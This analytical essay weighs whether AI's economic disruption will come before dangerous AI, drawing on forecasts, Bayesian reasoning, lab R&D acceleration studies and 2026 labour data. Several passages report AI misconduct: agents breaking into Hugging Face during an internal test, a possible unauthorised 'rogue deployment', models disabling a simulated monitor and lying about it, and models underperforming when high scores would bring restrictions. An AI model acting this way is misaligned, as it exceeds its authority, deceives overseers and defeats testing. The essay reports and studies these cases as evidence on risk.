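The three groups that matter most in the *AI 2027* scenario are the AI laboratories, the government and the military. The AI Futures Project argues that the most aggressive adopters determine how fast AI becomes important, so it makes little difference if a cautious hospital waits ten years. The laboratories are the most aggressive adopters. They face little regulation, their staff are unusually good with AI, and they can use a new model before anyone else has heard of it. Once their systems far exceeded human ability, the laboratories could use them to get past obstacles elsewhere, for instance by persuading officials to cut red tape.

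The same reasoning applies to deliberate misuse. A terrorist group that wants help with a pathogen has to adopt AI only once, and it doesn't need approval from a compliance department to do so.

Narayanan and Kapoor had predicted that automated research would increase gradually, with no single moment when self-improvement begins. The AI Futures Project agrees that there doesn't have to be such a moment, since its own forecasts reach a fast takeoff without sudden jumps. It compares the curve of its forecasts to the side of Mount Everest, which is continuous but steep.

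The 2025 guide expresses doubt that self-improvement is close, but replies that this is not the real disagreement between the two sides. It argues that self-improvement would matter less than the AI Futures Project believes, because many of the limits on an AI's power lie outside the AI. Redesigning itself would not give a system a factory, a drug licence or the right to move money.

This is the strongest part of the disruption-first case, and how much it proves depends on the kind of power in question. An AI would need years of cooperation from people to run the American economy, but much less to break into computers. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 while taking a test inside OpenAI, and no customer had to adopt them first. A break-in falls far short of lasting power over anybody, and defenders can repair the damage, but the attack shows that a system can harm outsiders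 before it reaches the market.

### Whether AI research is speeding up first

If laboratories are the first adopters, AI research should speed up before the rest of the economy does. In 2026, several organisations looked for such a speed-up, and most found one.

The best evidence is METR's estimate that the pace of progress in Anthropic's models on well-defined tasks has roughly doubled. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), a METR team spent 11 weeks at the company between August and October, examining internal data and interviewing roughly 15 employees. The team was confident that faster growth in computing power for training did not explain the change, and it found no obvious bottleneck that would stop the acceleration over the next year.

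The estimate is rough, ranging from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old pace depending on how the team analyses the benchmarks. It falls to 1.4 when the team includes models from other laboratories. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the team found most informative, so readers can't check it, and much of it had several plausible interpretations.

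Lifland and colleagues calculate that if AI caused about 80% of a doubling in the pace of progress, AI alone was multiplying that pace by about 1.7. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive of their model-based forecasts had put the chance of so large an effect by November below 4%. They expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, which roughly means that a company would rather dismiss all its human researchers than give up its AI ones. They put the chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028 at between 35 and 65%. On their forecast, then, AI could become able to replace researchers and office workers within months of each other, and the gap between the two would depend on how long offices take to use the new systems.

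Similarly, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), posted in September, announced that the company had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Researchers' use of coding agents was growing faster than that of other OpenAI teams, which is a small piece of evidence that dangerous AI would come before economic disruption. People still set the priorities and decided which results to pursue.

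OpenAI's figures from November vary more by task. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that the company's agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help and did well at checking training runs, but failed about three quarters of complex coding tasks on the software that runs its models.

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, uses internal data from OpenAI and Google to argue that forecasters have badly overestimated what AI can do in ordinary research. METR's chart implies that AI can complete 80% of tasks that are 33 times as long as those the same models complete at that rate in real work, according to OpenAI's data, and 41 times as long according to Google's. This is compatible with the 46% success rate, because an agent can finish nearly half of three-hour tasks and still fall far short of 80%. Reliability matters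 a great deal when each step of a project depends on the one before. However, Naam has little data from Anthropic, where the acceleration seems to be greatest.

The length of task AI can complete is itself hard to interpret. METR found that it rose from about an hour in March 2025 to as much as 27 hours in November 2026 for public models. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) recomputed earlier results on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks of 2 minutes and 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI. Progress from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than progress from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. This makes some of the early gains less impressive but is no reason to discount the later ones.

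A greater doubt is whether success on tasks with checkable answers carries over to the rest of research. Developers train models by rewarding correct results, which is easy in coding and mathematics and hard where nobody can say exactly what a good result is. When METR asked models to score philosophical arguments, the models did worse than people, according to Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Reports AI Models Lag on Judgment-Heavy Tasks* (2026). Choosing which experiment to run also depends partly on judgement.

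Google DeepMind supplied the clearest contrary evidence. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* reported in October 2026 that the laboratory had found no significant speed-up in its own progress, even though AI wrote most of its production code. Its internal index of capabilities had risen at a steady rate, and about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. The laboratory attributed a strong new model to more computing power and investment. But in an interview published on 29 November, its chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026).

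The two accounts may differ less than they seem to. The News International describes recursive self-improvement as AI helping scientists to design, train, debug and enhance its successors. A laboratory could rely heavily on such help and still progress at only a steady rate, if the easy gains were running out and it needed the help to maintain its pace. The situation may also have changed between October and late November. The October report is better evidence of how fast Google was moving at the time, because it gives measurements, while the interview gives an executive's impression.

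The evidence makes it likely that AI is speeding up AI research before it has much effect on the wider economy. Anthropic's progress has roughly doubled in pace, while the Federal Reserve staff paper finds only small effects on national productivity. The two results are not directly comparable, because one is based on benchmark scores and the other on output per hour. They are still enough to refute the claim that the economy must change first because laboratories adopt AI no faster than anyone else. Whether faster research leads to dangerous systems is a separate question, and the weak results on judgement are the best reason to doubt that it will do so soon.

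### Models that stay inside the company

A company can also use a model for months without selling it. On 24 November 2026, Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* that Anthropic and OpenAI both had models far more powerful than their public ones, and that these had been hard to contain or control in internal tests. Many employees no longer believed the strongest models could be released safely. Some were debating whether to keep future models for internal use only, though Anthropic said keeping a model internal does not make it safe.

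METR had studied this kind of danger earlier in the year, with access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) concluded that agents working inside the companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", in which a set of agents runs autonomously without human knowledge. The word "minimal" matters because starting a deployment unnoticed is much easier than keeping it going against people trying to stop it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's own early-warning threshold.

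Unreleased models also hide some of AI's progress from outsiders. Someone who looked only at public models could argue that the pace had not changed, apart from one sudden step. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the forecaster Peter Wildeford, who points out that the acceleration becomes clear when internal models are included.

National statistics show even less. Gross domestic product (GDP) adds up what people buy for final use and what businesses invest. A model that nobody outside the company can buy has no sales to count. American statisticians treat software and research that a firm produces for itself as investment, but they generally value it at what it cost to make. A model that cost a billion dollars to develop therefore adds about a billion to GDP, however capable it is. The data centre it runs on also counts as investment, but the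 figures for buildings and chips don't show what the chips are computing.

The sums are also small next to a national economy. Udinmwen reports that some OpenAI researchers use up to $23,000 worth of coding agents a day. If a thousand researchers used that much 250 days a year, the bill would be $5.75 billion, or about 0.02% of an American economy of some $30 trillion. If AI replaced ten thousand researchers in a single week, that could be one of the most important events in the history of technology. But even if none of them found other work, the unemployment rate would rise by less than a hundredth of a percentage point, which is too little to show up in the monthly jobs report.

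Companies have strong reasons to release what they build. They need revenue to pay for computing power, and a rival may sell something similar if they hold back. These pressures have usually kept the delay between building a model and releasing it short, which supports the view that disruption would come first. But if companies withhold models because those models are hard to control, the models that most deserve concern will be the least likely to affect jobs or output.

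### What would favour each order

Stable employment figures are poor evidence either way. Narayanan and Kapoor expect them because diffusion is slow, Karnofsky because lasting unemployment would require extraordinarily broad AI, and Leicht because automation will look ordinary at first. A disappointing new model is also weak evidence about diffusion. In their 2025 guide, Narayanan and Kapoor complain about readers who became more sympathetic to their thesis after OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed them, since the thesis predicts slow effects even if AI's abilities advance rapidly.

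The case that economic disruption will come first would be stronger if wages, prices or output per hour began to shift markedly in the occupations that use AI most, while laboratories still needed people to choose their experiments. It would also be stronger if a second assessment found that Anthropic's research had slowed to near its old pace despite more capable agents. That would suggest that computing power or human judgement limits research much as outside institutions limit the spread of AI. Prompt release of the strongest models would also strengthen the case, because customers would start using them at about the same time as the laboratories.

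The danger-first view makes riskier predictions, and some can be tested soon. If a laboratory preferred its AI researchers to its human ones in 2027 while national productivity grew at its usual rate, AI would clearly have changed research before it changed the economy. If, by the end of 2028, agents still could not design an evaluation that METR's staff found useful, the forecast behind the view would look badly wrong. A widening gap between companies' internal and public models would support the view, particularly if companies gave safety as the reason. So would a test in which internal agents started an unauthorised operation and kept it running after staff tried to shut it down.

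Disruption and danger could also arrive at about the same time. In that case, revenue would keep multiplying, growth would rise well above its historical range, and laboratories would be automating their research, all within the same year or two. Statisticians would see this happening, but with a delay. The first estimate of a quarter's GDP comes out about a month after the quarter ends, and revisions follow for years. At METR's current doubling time of 3.6 months, the length of task that AI can complete would more than double between the start of a quarter and the first estimate of its GDP.

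## What economic evidence can and cannot show about catastrophic risk

Anyone who takes comfort from an economy that AI has not disrupted is assuming that economic figures would look different if dangerous AI were on its way. How much comfort they should take depends on how likely the same figures would be if the danger were real.

### How far a calm economy should change a belief

Bayes' rule is the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence. Let D stand for "dangerous AI will arrive within ten years" and C for "the economy is calm today". The vertical bar means "given", so P(D | C) is the probability of D given C:

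P(D | C) = P(C | D) × P(D) ÷ [P(C | D) × P(D) + P(C | not D) × P(not D)]

If the economy is calm, the chance that dangerous AI is on the way equals the probability of both being true, divided by the probability that the economy is calm for any reason.

In this example, which uses illustrative figures, an economist starts with a 20% belief in D, the claim that dangerous AI is coming. If it isn't coming, she gives the economy a 90% chance of being calm rather than 100%, because harmless AI might still disrupt it. Out of 1,000 possible worlds, then, dangerous AI is coming in 200, and 720 of the other 800 have calm economies. If only a tenth of the 200 dangerous worlds are calm, dangerous AI is coming in 20 of the 740 calm worlds, so seeing a calm economy should lower her belief in D to about 3%. The table repeats the calculation for other assumptions and adds what she should believe if she saw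 disruption instead.

| Chance of a calm economy if dangerous AI is coming | Belief in D after seeing calm | Belief in D after seeing disruption |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 3% | 69% |
| 50% | 12% | 56% |
| 80% | 18% | 33% |

Her starting belief is the same in every row, and only her view of whether disruption would come before danger changes. A reader persuaded by Hanson might choose the first row and a reader persuaded by Kokotajlo the last, so the same jobs report would leave them with very different beliefs. Readers can't use the report to settle the order of events, because they have to assume an order before they can interpret it.

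The first row also requires disruption to come early. If AI becomes dangerous in eight years and disrupts the labour market two years before that, the economy will be calm today even though disruption comes first. The 10% figure makes sense only for someone who expects many years of visible disruption before the danger, or who is asking about a danger that is already close.

Critics sometimes complain that people who worry about AI ignore calm economic figures but would treat bad ones as proof. The last row shows that it can be consistent to react more strongly to disruption than to calm. Calm barely changes the economist's estimate of the danger because she expected it either way, while disruption would surprise her and is twice as likely if danger is coming. But she can't dismiss calm figures as worthless and then count job losses as evidence of danger, because if calm is exactly as likely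 with danger as without it, so is disruption.

She also should not apply the rule again each year as if every calm year were independent evidence. In the middle row, applying it three times would lower her estimate from 20% to about 4%. But if firms are slow to adopt AI, that slowness explains all three calm years, and the second and third add much less evidence than the first.

There is also a case against using a single probability. *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, argues that uncertainty about AI risk comes mostly from ignorance rather than randomness. It gives the example of a die that you know has a star on one side and may have stars on three others. The chance of rolling a star is at least one in six but could be as high as four in six. Likewise, an economist who has no idea which row to choose might do better to report a range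 of 3 to 18% than to average the rows and report 11%.

### The parts of the catastrophic claim

So far D has meant only that dangerous AI arrives. A catastrophe through loss of control requires four conditions: AI becomes capable enough, it pursues aims people did not intend, safeguards fail, and the harm cannot be undone. In deliberate misuse, a person supplies the bad aim, but the other three conditions still matter.

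In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) divided the claim more finely, into six premises, gave each a rough probability, and arrived at about a 5% chance of such a catastrophe by 2070. Economic data bear on the first two premises, that powerful AI agents will become possible and affordable to build and that people will have strong incentives to build them. Sales figures are good evidence of the incentives but little help in assessing the other four premises: that AI with the right aims will be much harder to build than AI that merely looks good enough to use, that some systems with the wrong aims will seek power, that this will end with humanity losing all power, and that such a loss would be an existential catastrophe.

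Even as evidence of capability, economic data cover only abilities that somebody pays for. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) lists abilities that matter for loss of control, including evading oversight, recognising a test and making copies of oneself on new machines. Employers don't seek these abilities. But an AI that escaped control would probably also need to write software and carry out long plans without help, and companies pay well for both. If AI has had little economic effect, that is some evidence that it lacks these two abilities, though it could also mean that firms have not yet put them to use.

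Mass job loss would not show that AI had the wrong aims. Employers would mostly replace people with systems that did what they were told, so a wave of redundancies might even suggest that AI was behaving well in ordinary work. That would be limited reassurance, because a system can perform well without having learned the intended goal. Bengio and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers trained an AI agent to collect a coin that was always in the same place. The agent succeeded during training, but when the researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot.

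A stable economy would not show that AI was safe either. If firms found that their AI agents lied about finishing work or ignored instructions, they would buy fewer of them. Output and employment would then stay closer to normal because the systems had the wrong aims.

Economic data have some bearing on safeguards. Bengio and colleagues argue that the danger a system poses depends partly on how critical its setting is, what it can access and what it may do without asking. A bank that lets agents move money has given them permissions that a customer-service chatbot lacks. Rising adoption can therefore increase risk as well as indicate growing ability, but a national adoption rate doesn't distinguish the bank's agents from the chatbot.

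All four parts have to hold, so their probabilities multiply. If, again for illustration, each has a 50% chance when the ones before it hold, the chance of catastrophe is about 6%. Economic upheaval that made the first part certain would raise this only to 12.5%, because the other three probabilities would not change. If figures showing little economic change justified cutting the first part to 10%, the total would fall to a little over 1%. In principle, then, economic evidence could do more to undermine the catastrophic claim than to establish it. This is the best argument for the credibility test, but it depends on such figures being good evidence that AI is weak.

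Some sceptics would keep their doubts through any amount of economic upheaval, even if AI took over every office job in the country. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) examines the argument that AI agents with the wrong aims would disempower humanity. Some degree of misalignment in such agents would be unsurprising, but the argument requires a much stronger kind, and these sceptics want a reason to expect it.

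### What failed job forecasts prove

Some people also reason that if AI doesn't cause mass unemployment, perhaps nobody should believe the warnings of possible extinction either, since the heads of AI companies have forecast both. In *Russell's Teapot* (2026), Servaas Storm, an economist at Delft University of Technology, comes close to this argument by grouping the two forecasts together as "unfalsifiable predictions, untethered from evidence" that keep investors excited. The title refers to the philosopher Bertrand Russell's example of someone claiming that a china teapot, too small for any telescope to find, orbits the sun. Nobody could disprove this, but Russell thought it would be absurd to demand belief on that ground, and that the burden of proof lay with the person making the claim.

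Storm is right about the burden of proof, and right that executives who need to raise money have a motive to exaggerate how powerful their products are. That is a reason to discount what they say about both AI's economic effects and its existential risk. It applies much less to academics and campaigners who have nothing to sell.

The charge of unfalsifiability doesn't fit the job forecasts well. In February 2026 Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI business, said that AI agents could replace every white-collar job within 18 months, which anyone can check in August 2027. Storm also points out that Suleyman expected AI to have largely stopped making things up by 2025 and that it had not, so that forecast was falsifiable too. Extinction is closer to Russell's teapot, since nobody would be left to confirm it, but researchers can investigate the steps that would lead to it.

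*Russell's Teapot*, Storm's shorter version for the Institute for New Economic Thinking, adds an older example. In 2013 Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne estimated that nearly 47% of American jobs were at high risk of automation, but employment data for more than 600 occupations up to 2024 did not support this. They were estimating which jobs machines could potentially do over "perhaps a decade or two", and the estimate involved no claim about extinction. Storm's case against superintelligence relies heavily on the view that language models cannot reason and that making them larger has reached a dead end. That view was already bold in April 2026, and it is much harder to defend now that models complete tasks that take people a week.

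A failed job forecast weakens a warning of extinction to the extent that the two rest on the same assumptions. Sam Altman has made both a job forecast and an extinction warning. If he expected whole job categories to vanish because he thought AI would soon be able to do almost anything, and that proved wrong, his extinction warning would be weaker too. If the jobs survived because companies were slow to reorganise, he would have been wrong about companies, which has little bearing on extinction. Either failure would hardly weaken Karnofsky's warning, because he thinks AI could become dangerous while everyone still has work.

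The arguments about jobs and extinction also differ. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2025) used language models to identify the arguments about AI in 493 episodes of the Lex Fridman podcast. About half of the guests' conclusions on existential risk were pessimistic, compared with 30% of those on jobs. On jobs, guests mainly disagreed about whether history is still a good guide, since earlier machines created new work to replace what they destroyed. On extinction, they mainly disagreed about whether developers can foresee and control what they build. Low unemployment would support the optimists about jobs but would be little evidence that developers can control AI. One podcast's guests are not a representative sample, and the study did not measure how many speakers were pessimistic about both, but the difference in reasoning is clear enough.

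A 2022 forecasting tournament provides a rough test of whether being wrong about the near future discredits someone's views on extinction. In it, 169 experts and "superforecasters", people with outstanding forecasting records, made predictions on subjects from clean energy to AI. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, accuracy on the 38 questions with known answers was almost uncorrelated with beliefs about existential risk. Both groups underestimated AI. The superforecasters, who were much less worried about extinction, had given an average probability of 9.7% to the results that AI later achieved on four benchmarks, compared with 24.6% from the experts. This suggests that a poor short-term record is weak grounds for dismissing either side, but it doesn't show that the experts are right about extinction, and the resolved questions did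 not include mass job loss.

### Risk without economic gain

In the summer of 2024, economists could find almost no effect of AI on productivity. The neuroscientist Erik Hoel drew nearly the opposite lesson from this in *All the existential risk, none of the economic impact*, an essay in his newsletter, The Intrinsic Perspective. The lack of effect did not surprise him, because he had proposed a "supply paradox": AI learns best where data are plentiful, but people produce huge amounts of data mainly in fields that pay badly, such as internet commentary.

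Hoel still thinks the danger is real. He argues that humans dominate the planet because they are its most intelligent species, so creating something equally intelligent is dangerous in the long run, whether the trouble comes in 2030 or in a century. He quotes the line "Chimpanzees should be careful about inventing humans." He concludes that people have made a bad trade if AI brings that risk without prosperity.

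A reader commented on the essay that an AI able to threaten humanity would also have to be good at useful work such as coding. This is a fair objection to anyone who thinks a useless AI could be an immediate threat. But Hoel was writing about what AI may eventually become, and a few calm years are weak evidence about a risk that might take a century to arrive. His supply paradox gives some reason to expect a delay, because the specialist data needed for advanced science are also scarce.

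Storm treats a lack of economic impact as a reason to dismiss the danger, while Hoel argues that it removes the main reason to tolerate the danger. Both can be partly right. Weak economic results should lower the estimated risk a little, by the reasoning in the table, but they also mean society would lose less by being careful.

### Tests, audits and incidents

In the spring of 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics, and asked them what evidence by 2030 would change their minds. The median worried participant's estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 fell from 25% to 20% during the project, while the median sceptic's rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* reports that questions about near-term economic effects were not among those that mattered most.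 One was whether American growth would average at least 4% a year from 2023 to 2030, and the median member of each group would not have changed their forecast whatever the answer. Some thought growth had little to do with the risk, and others noted that America had grown that fast in the late 1990s. Participants also considered, over a longer period, whether growth would exceed 15% in a single year, which would have raised the median sceptic's forecast to 0.5%.

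Both groups cared more about whether METR or a similar body would find that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. Such a finding would have raised the median sceptic's forecast about tenfold, to 1%, and years without one would have reassured the worried group. Even so, the institute expected that answering one of the best questions would close only about 5% of the gap between the two sides.

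Capability tests like this bear on the first part of the catastrophic claim, as economic data do, but they measure the relevant abilities directly and usually sooner. Audits of behaviour bear on the second part, about which economic data reveal almost nothing. Bengio and colleagues describe tests in which researchers told models to achieve a goal "at all costs", and some models disabled a simulated monitoring system and then made false statements about what they had done. Real incidents can also test safeguards. The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face by AI agents is evidence of both unintended behaviour and failed safeguards.

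Direct evidence has its own weaknesses. Telling a model to succeed no matter what invites bad behaviour, so a laboratory result may exaggerate what the model would do at work. Tests can also miss danger. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) lists as a precondition that some systems will know whether they are in training or in real use. OpenAI's o3 model has since written, while working through a test, that the task might be a test. Other models have scored lower than usual when told that a high score would lead to restrictions. Incidents are harder to fake, but they are rare, and people have recovered from every one so far, so the fourth part of the claim still rests largely on theory.

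Economic data are a useful check on test results, because a model can't change national output by detecting that it is being observed. Bengio and colleagues warn that good test results often overstate how useful a system is in practice. If a model matches accountants in a test but accounting firms keep redoing its work, the test was probably too easy. No comparable check exists for the ability to deceive a monitor, because customers don't pay for that ability.

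## What employment and output figures show by late 2026

The headline figures alone show little sign of upheaval since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. US unemployment was 4.0% in November 2026, half a percentage point lower than a year earlier, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *The Employment Situation* (2026). Unemployment among graduates fell by the same amount.

| | November 2025 | November 2026 |
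| --- | --- | --- |
| Unemployment rate | 4.5% | 4.0% |
| Unemployment rate, graduates aged 25 and over | 2.9% | 2.4% |
| Share of people aged 16 and over working or looking for work | 62.5% | 61.8% |
| Share of people aged 16 and over in work | 59.6% | 59.3% |

The bottom two rows are weaker. The unemployment rate fell over the year because fewer people were looking for work, and people generally count as unemployed only while they are looking. The share of people with jobs fell slightly. Employers had been adding an average of 67,000 jobs a month, but in November they cut 6,000, when forecasters had expected a gain of 90,000. CBS News' *U.S. labor market unexpectedly shed 6,000 jobs in November* (2026) links the stall to high interest rates and inflation.

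The unemployment rate excludes people who have stopped looking for work, so it would not show if AI were making people give up. The bureau separately counts people who want a job but have stopped looking because they believe none exists for them. There were only 328,000 of them in November, 120,000 fewer than in October.

The figure for graduates starts at age 25, so it leaves out most people in their first job after university. The best evidence that AI is affecting employment concerns people of about that age.

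### Young workers in exposed jobs

That evidence comes from ADP, which runs payroll for firms employing over 26 million Americans. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, the Stanford economists Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) followed a fixed set of those firms from January 2021 to June 2026. Together the firms had 3.5 to 5 million full-time workers in any month. The economists sorted occupations into five groups by AI exposure, an estimate of how much of an occupation's work AI could do or is already doing, and compared employment by group and age.

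The sample showed no widespread job losses. Across all ages, employment rose by about 6% between November 2022 and June 2026, and by about 4% in the most exposed group. But among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups and grew by about 10% in the other three. Employment of young workers in the exposed groups was therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the other three (89 workers instead of 110 for every 100 at the start). The shortfall was 15% in July 2025. Experienced workers showed no comparable gap.

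Young people's employment fell mostly because firms hired fewer of them, rather than because firms dismissed those they had. Base pay showed no similar change. The losses were largest in occupations where people use AI to do tasks for them, while employment held steady or grew where people mainly use it to help them do the tasks themselves. One explanation the economists offer is that AI can replace written knowledge, which is mostly what new graduates have, more easily than it can replace experience.

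A 19% shortfall is large, but it affects a small group of workers. Workers aged 22 to 25 held 7.4% of the jobs in a similar ADP sample in November 2022. Even if all of them had worked in exposed occupations, a 19% shortfall would amount to about 1.4% of all jobs, which is hard to detect in national employment because the total changes for many other reasons.

The Stanford Digital Economy Lab and ADP now publish monthly figures of this kind as the Canaries Dashboard, which covers 25,000 firms. Those firms employed 4.6 million workers in more than 730 occupations when ChatGPT appeared. *'We are driving in the fog'* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reported in July 2026 that the dashboard showed employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in exposed jobs shrinking by more than 4% a year. An earlier release from ADP Research gave the rate as 3.8%. These rates don't conflict with the 19% figure, which measures how far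 the group has fallen behind another group rather than how fast it is shrinking.

Two details in the dashboard suggest that AI doesn't explain all of the weakness in employment. In the October update, employment of young women had fallen over the past year by 5.4% in the most exposed fifth of occupations, but it had also fallen by 3.6% in the least exposed fifth, so something besides AI exposure was clearly hurting it. Employment of young men had fallen by 3.1% in the most exposed fifth and risen by 1.1% in the least exposed. Among workers of all ages, growth has slowed in exposed and unexposed jobs alike. ADP Research found that employment had grown by 1.1% a year in exposed occupations since ChatGPT's release and by 2% a year in the least exposed. Richardson reports in *Employment in AI-exposed occupations rose slightly in July* that it grew by only 0.1% and 1.1% respectively in the year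 to July 2026, which left the difference between the two groups almost unchanged.

Brynjolfsson and his co-authors are careful about causes too, calling their results descriptive and listing several reasons for doubt. Some exposed occupations were already on a different path before ChatGPT, particularly around the pandemic. The gap is smaller in national surveys, and it also shrinks when they allow for how much education each occupation requires. That could mean the market for graduates weakened for some other reason, or that AI is best at the work graduates do.

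The timing only partly fits AI as the cause. SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford, notes that other researchers have found similar effects on young workers in the United States and Britain beginning in 2022. ChatGPT came out only at the end of that year, so it can't explain much of what happened that year. According to the dashboard's notes, the declines become statistically significant only in 2024 under the broadest set of controls, and the earlier ones probably had other causes. But the gap kept widening into mid-2026, and it persists when the economists exclude technology firms and computer occupations. AI probably caused some of the shortfall, and more of the recent widening than of the original drop.

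### Studies that find little or no effect

The Budget Lab at Yale, a policy research centre, tracks the mix of occupations across the whole labour market. If AI were automating jobs at scale, the occupations most at risk should be losing workers to the others. Brookings' *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse for now* reports that the lab's first analysis found mostly stability in the 33 months after ChatGPT's release. A later report, summarised in Briefly's *If AI is roiling the job market, the data isn’t showing it*, found that the mix was still not changing fast enough to suggest a massive shift, and that people from highly exposed jobs were not staying unemployed for longer. In 2026, Traders Union's *U.S. labor market sees limited AI job disruption, Yale analysis finds* reported that the lab saw only a modest effect on employment, similar to that of computers and the internet.

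The Yale and Stanford studies can both be right, because the Yale measure could not have detected the Stanford result. If a software company employs one fewer programmer aged 23 and one more aged 40, the number of programmers and the mix of occupations stay the same.

A Danish study fits less well with the view that AI is shutting young people out of jobs. In *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) surveyed 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces in late 2024, in 11 occupations where AI chatbots should have mattered most, such as software development, journalism and customer support. They linked the answers to official records of pay and hours, which let them compare workers who had taken up chatbots with similar workers who had not, before and after the chatbots arrived.

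The average effect on earnings and hours was close to zero, and the estimates were precise enough to rule out effects larger than 2%. This held even for workers who used chatbots every day. Low use does not explain this result. Where employers encouraged chatbots, supplied them and trained people to use them, 93% of workers had tried one on the job and 19% said they saved more than an hour a day. Most users (85%) spent the time they saved on other tasks. A few had moved into better-paid occupations where chatbots were more useful, and their earnings had grown 12 percentage points faster than other workers', but there were too few of them to raise the average.

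Humlum and Vestergaard found that employment of young workers in exposed occupations had fallen in Denmark, as it had in the United States. But it had fallen no more at workplaces that encouraged chatbot use than at those that did not, which suggests that something other than chatbots caused the decline.

This is better evidence about causes than the American payroll data, because it uses what each workplace did rather than a score for the whole occupation. But comparing adopters with others can miss an effect that reaches both, for example if a firm without chatbots stops hiring trainees because it expects to need fewer of them soon. The records also end in December 2024, so they provide a good deal of evidence about chatbots but very little about AI's effects in 2026. At the end of 2024, an AI model could handle tasks that take a person minutes, and the agents that now work for hours on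 their own had barely appeared.

Brookings' review, *Research on AI and the labor market*, concludes that the evidence is inconclusive and that claims of harm to particular groups are premature. That is a fair judgement about causes, but the shortfall among young workers exists whatever its cause.

### Exposure, interest rates and excuses

Part of the disagreement arises because exposure to AI is measured in different ways. Lichtenberg describes a comparison of five measures by Torsten Slok, chief economist of the investment firm Apollo Global Management. Two use records of what people do with AI, one from Anthropic's Claude and the other from Microsoft's Copilot. The third relies on human experts to judge which skills AI could replace, the fourth asks ChatGPT to rate its own usefulness for each task, and the fifth counts mentions of AI skills in job advertisements. The last three give systematically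 higher scores than the two based on usage records, because people may not yet have found it worthwhile to use AI for some tasks it could do.

Slok found that the five disagree most about the jobs people most want to call at risk, such as telemarketers, tax preparers and writers. This disagreement matters a great deal to people in those jobs. It weakens the Stanford result less, because that result relies mainly on ratings by an AI model but holds up under several other measures.

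Interest rates are a more serious rival explanation. Central banks raised them sharply in 2022, just before ChatGPT arrived, and firms short of money often stop hiring beginners first. But Brynjolfsson and colleagues still found the gap after accounting for each occupation's sensitivity to interest rates, and the gap has kept growing long after rates peaked. Rates are therefore unlikely to explain all of it.

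The effects of AI and interest rates on employment are hard to separate. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (2026), the economist Jason Furman points out that the AI boom is adding demand to an economy that already had full employment and above-target inflation. The Federal Reserve responds with higher interest rates, which hold back other investment, such as housing. A builder who loses work as a result loses it partly because of AI, though no measure of exposure to AI would rank builders near the top.

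Companies' explanations for layoffs are not much help in judging AI's effect on employment. Ilian Mihov, an economist at the business school INSEAD, told a Chinese business news outlet that large technology firms that blame AI for layoffs are using it as an excuse, having hired too many people during and after the pandemic. *AI真的提高了生产力了吗？* ("Has AI really raised productivity?"; 冯, 2026) reports him saying that an executive at one such company had privately called the cuts "right-sizing". Critics call blaming AI in this way "AI washing". Companies may also understate AI's role. Amazon cut more than 30,000 jobs within a few months, from October 2025, while investing heavily in AI, and said it was doing so to reduce bureaucracy. If AI's main effect is that firms hire fewer young people, layoff announcements would not show it.

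### Data centres and output

AI has had a much more obvious effect on investment. Furman puts spending on data centres and the equipment inside them at about 2.5% of American GDP, or roughly $840 billion a year. That is already more than telephone and fibre-optic companies spent at the height of their late-1990s boom. But he estimates that this spending has raised GDP by only about 0.3%.

He got this figure by running the Federal Reserve's large model of the American economy with and without the boom. He counted only the spending above its earlier trend, which had reached 1.3% of GDP by the third quarter of 2026, and assumed that three quarters of it went on imports, mostly computers. Spending on an imported chip counts as American investment but is then subtracted as an import, so it adds nothing to GDP. Without the imports, the extra spending comes to about 0.3% of GDP.

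The boom's rise in share prices has made people richer, and they have spent some of the gain. Including this spending doubles Furman's estimate to 0.6% of GDP and puts unemployment about 0.3 percentage points lower than it would otherwise have been. Furman notes that this is one model, and it leaves out any gain from people using AI to work faster.

Rising unemployment is an awkward signal to wait for, because AI's clearest effect so far has been to lower unemployment. The reduction of 0.3 percentage points is about half a million people in a labour force of 170 million, so AI could have put that many out of work without raising the rate. The reverse problem would arise if the boom collapsed, which in Furman's model would take about half a percentage point off growth in the following year. That slowdown would be an effect of AI, but it would happen because the technology had disappointed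 investors and would not suggest that AI was becoming dangerous.

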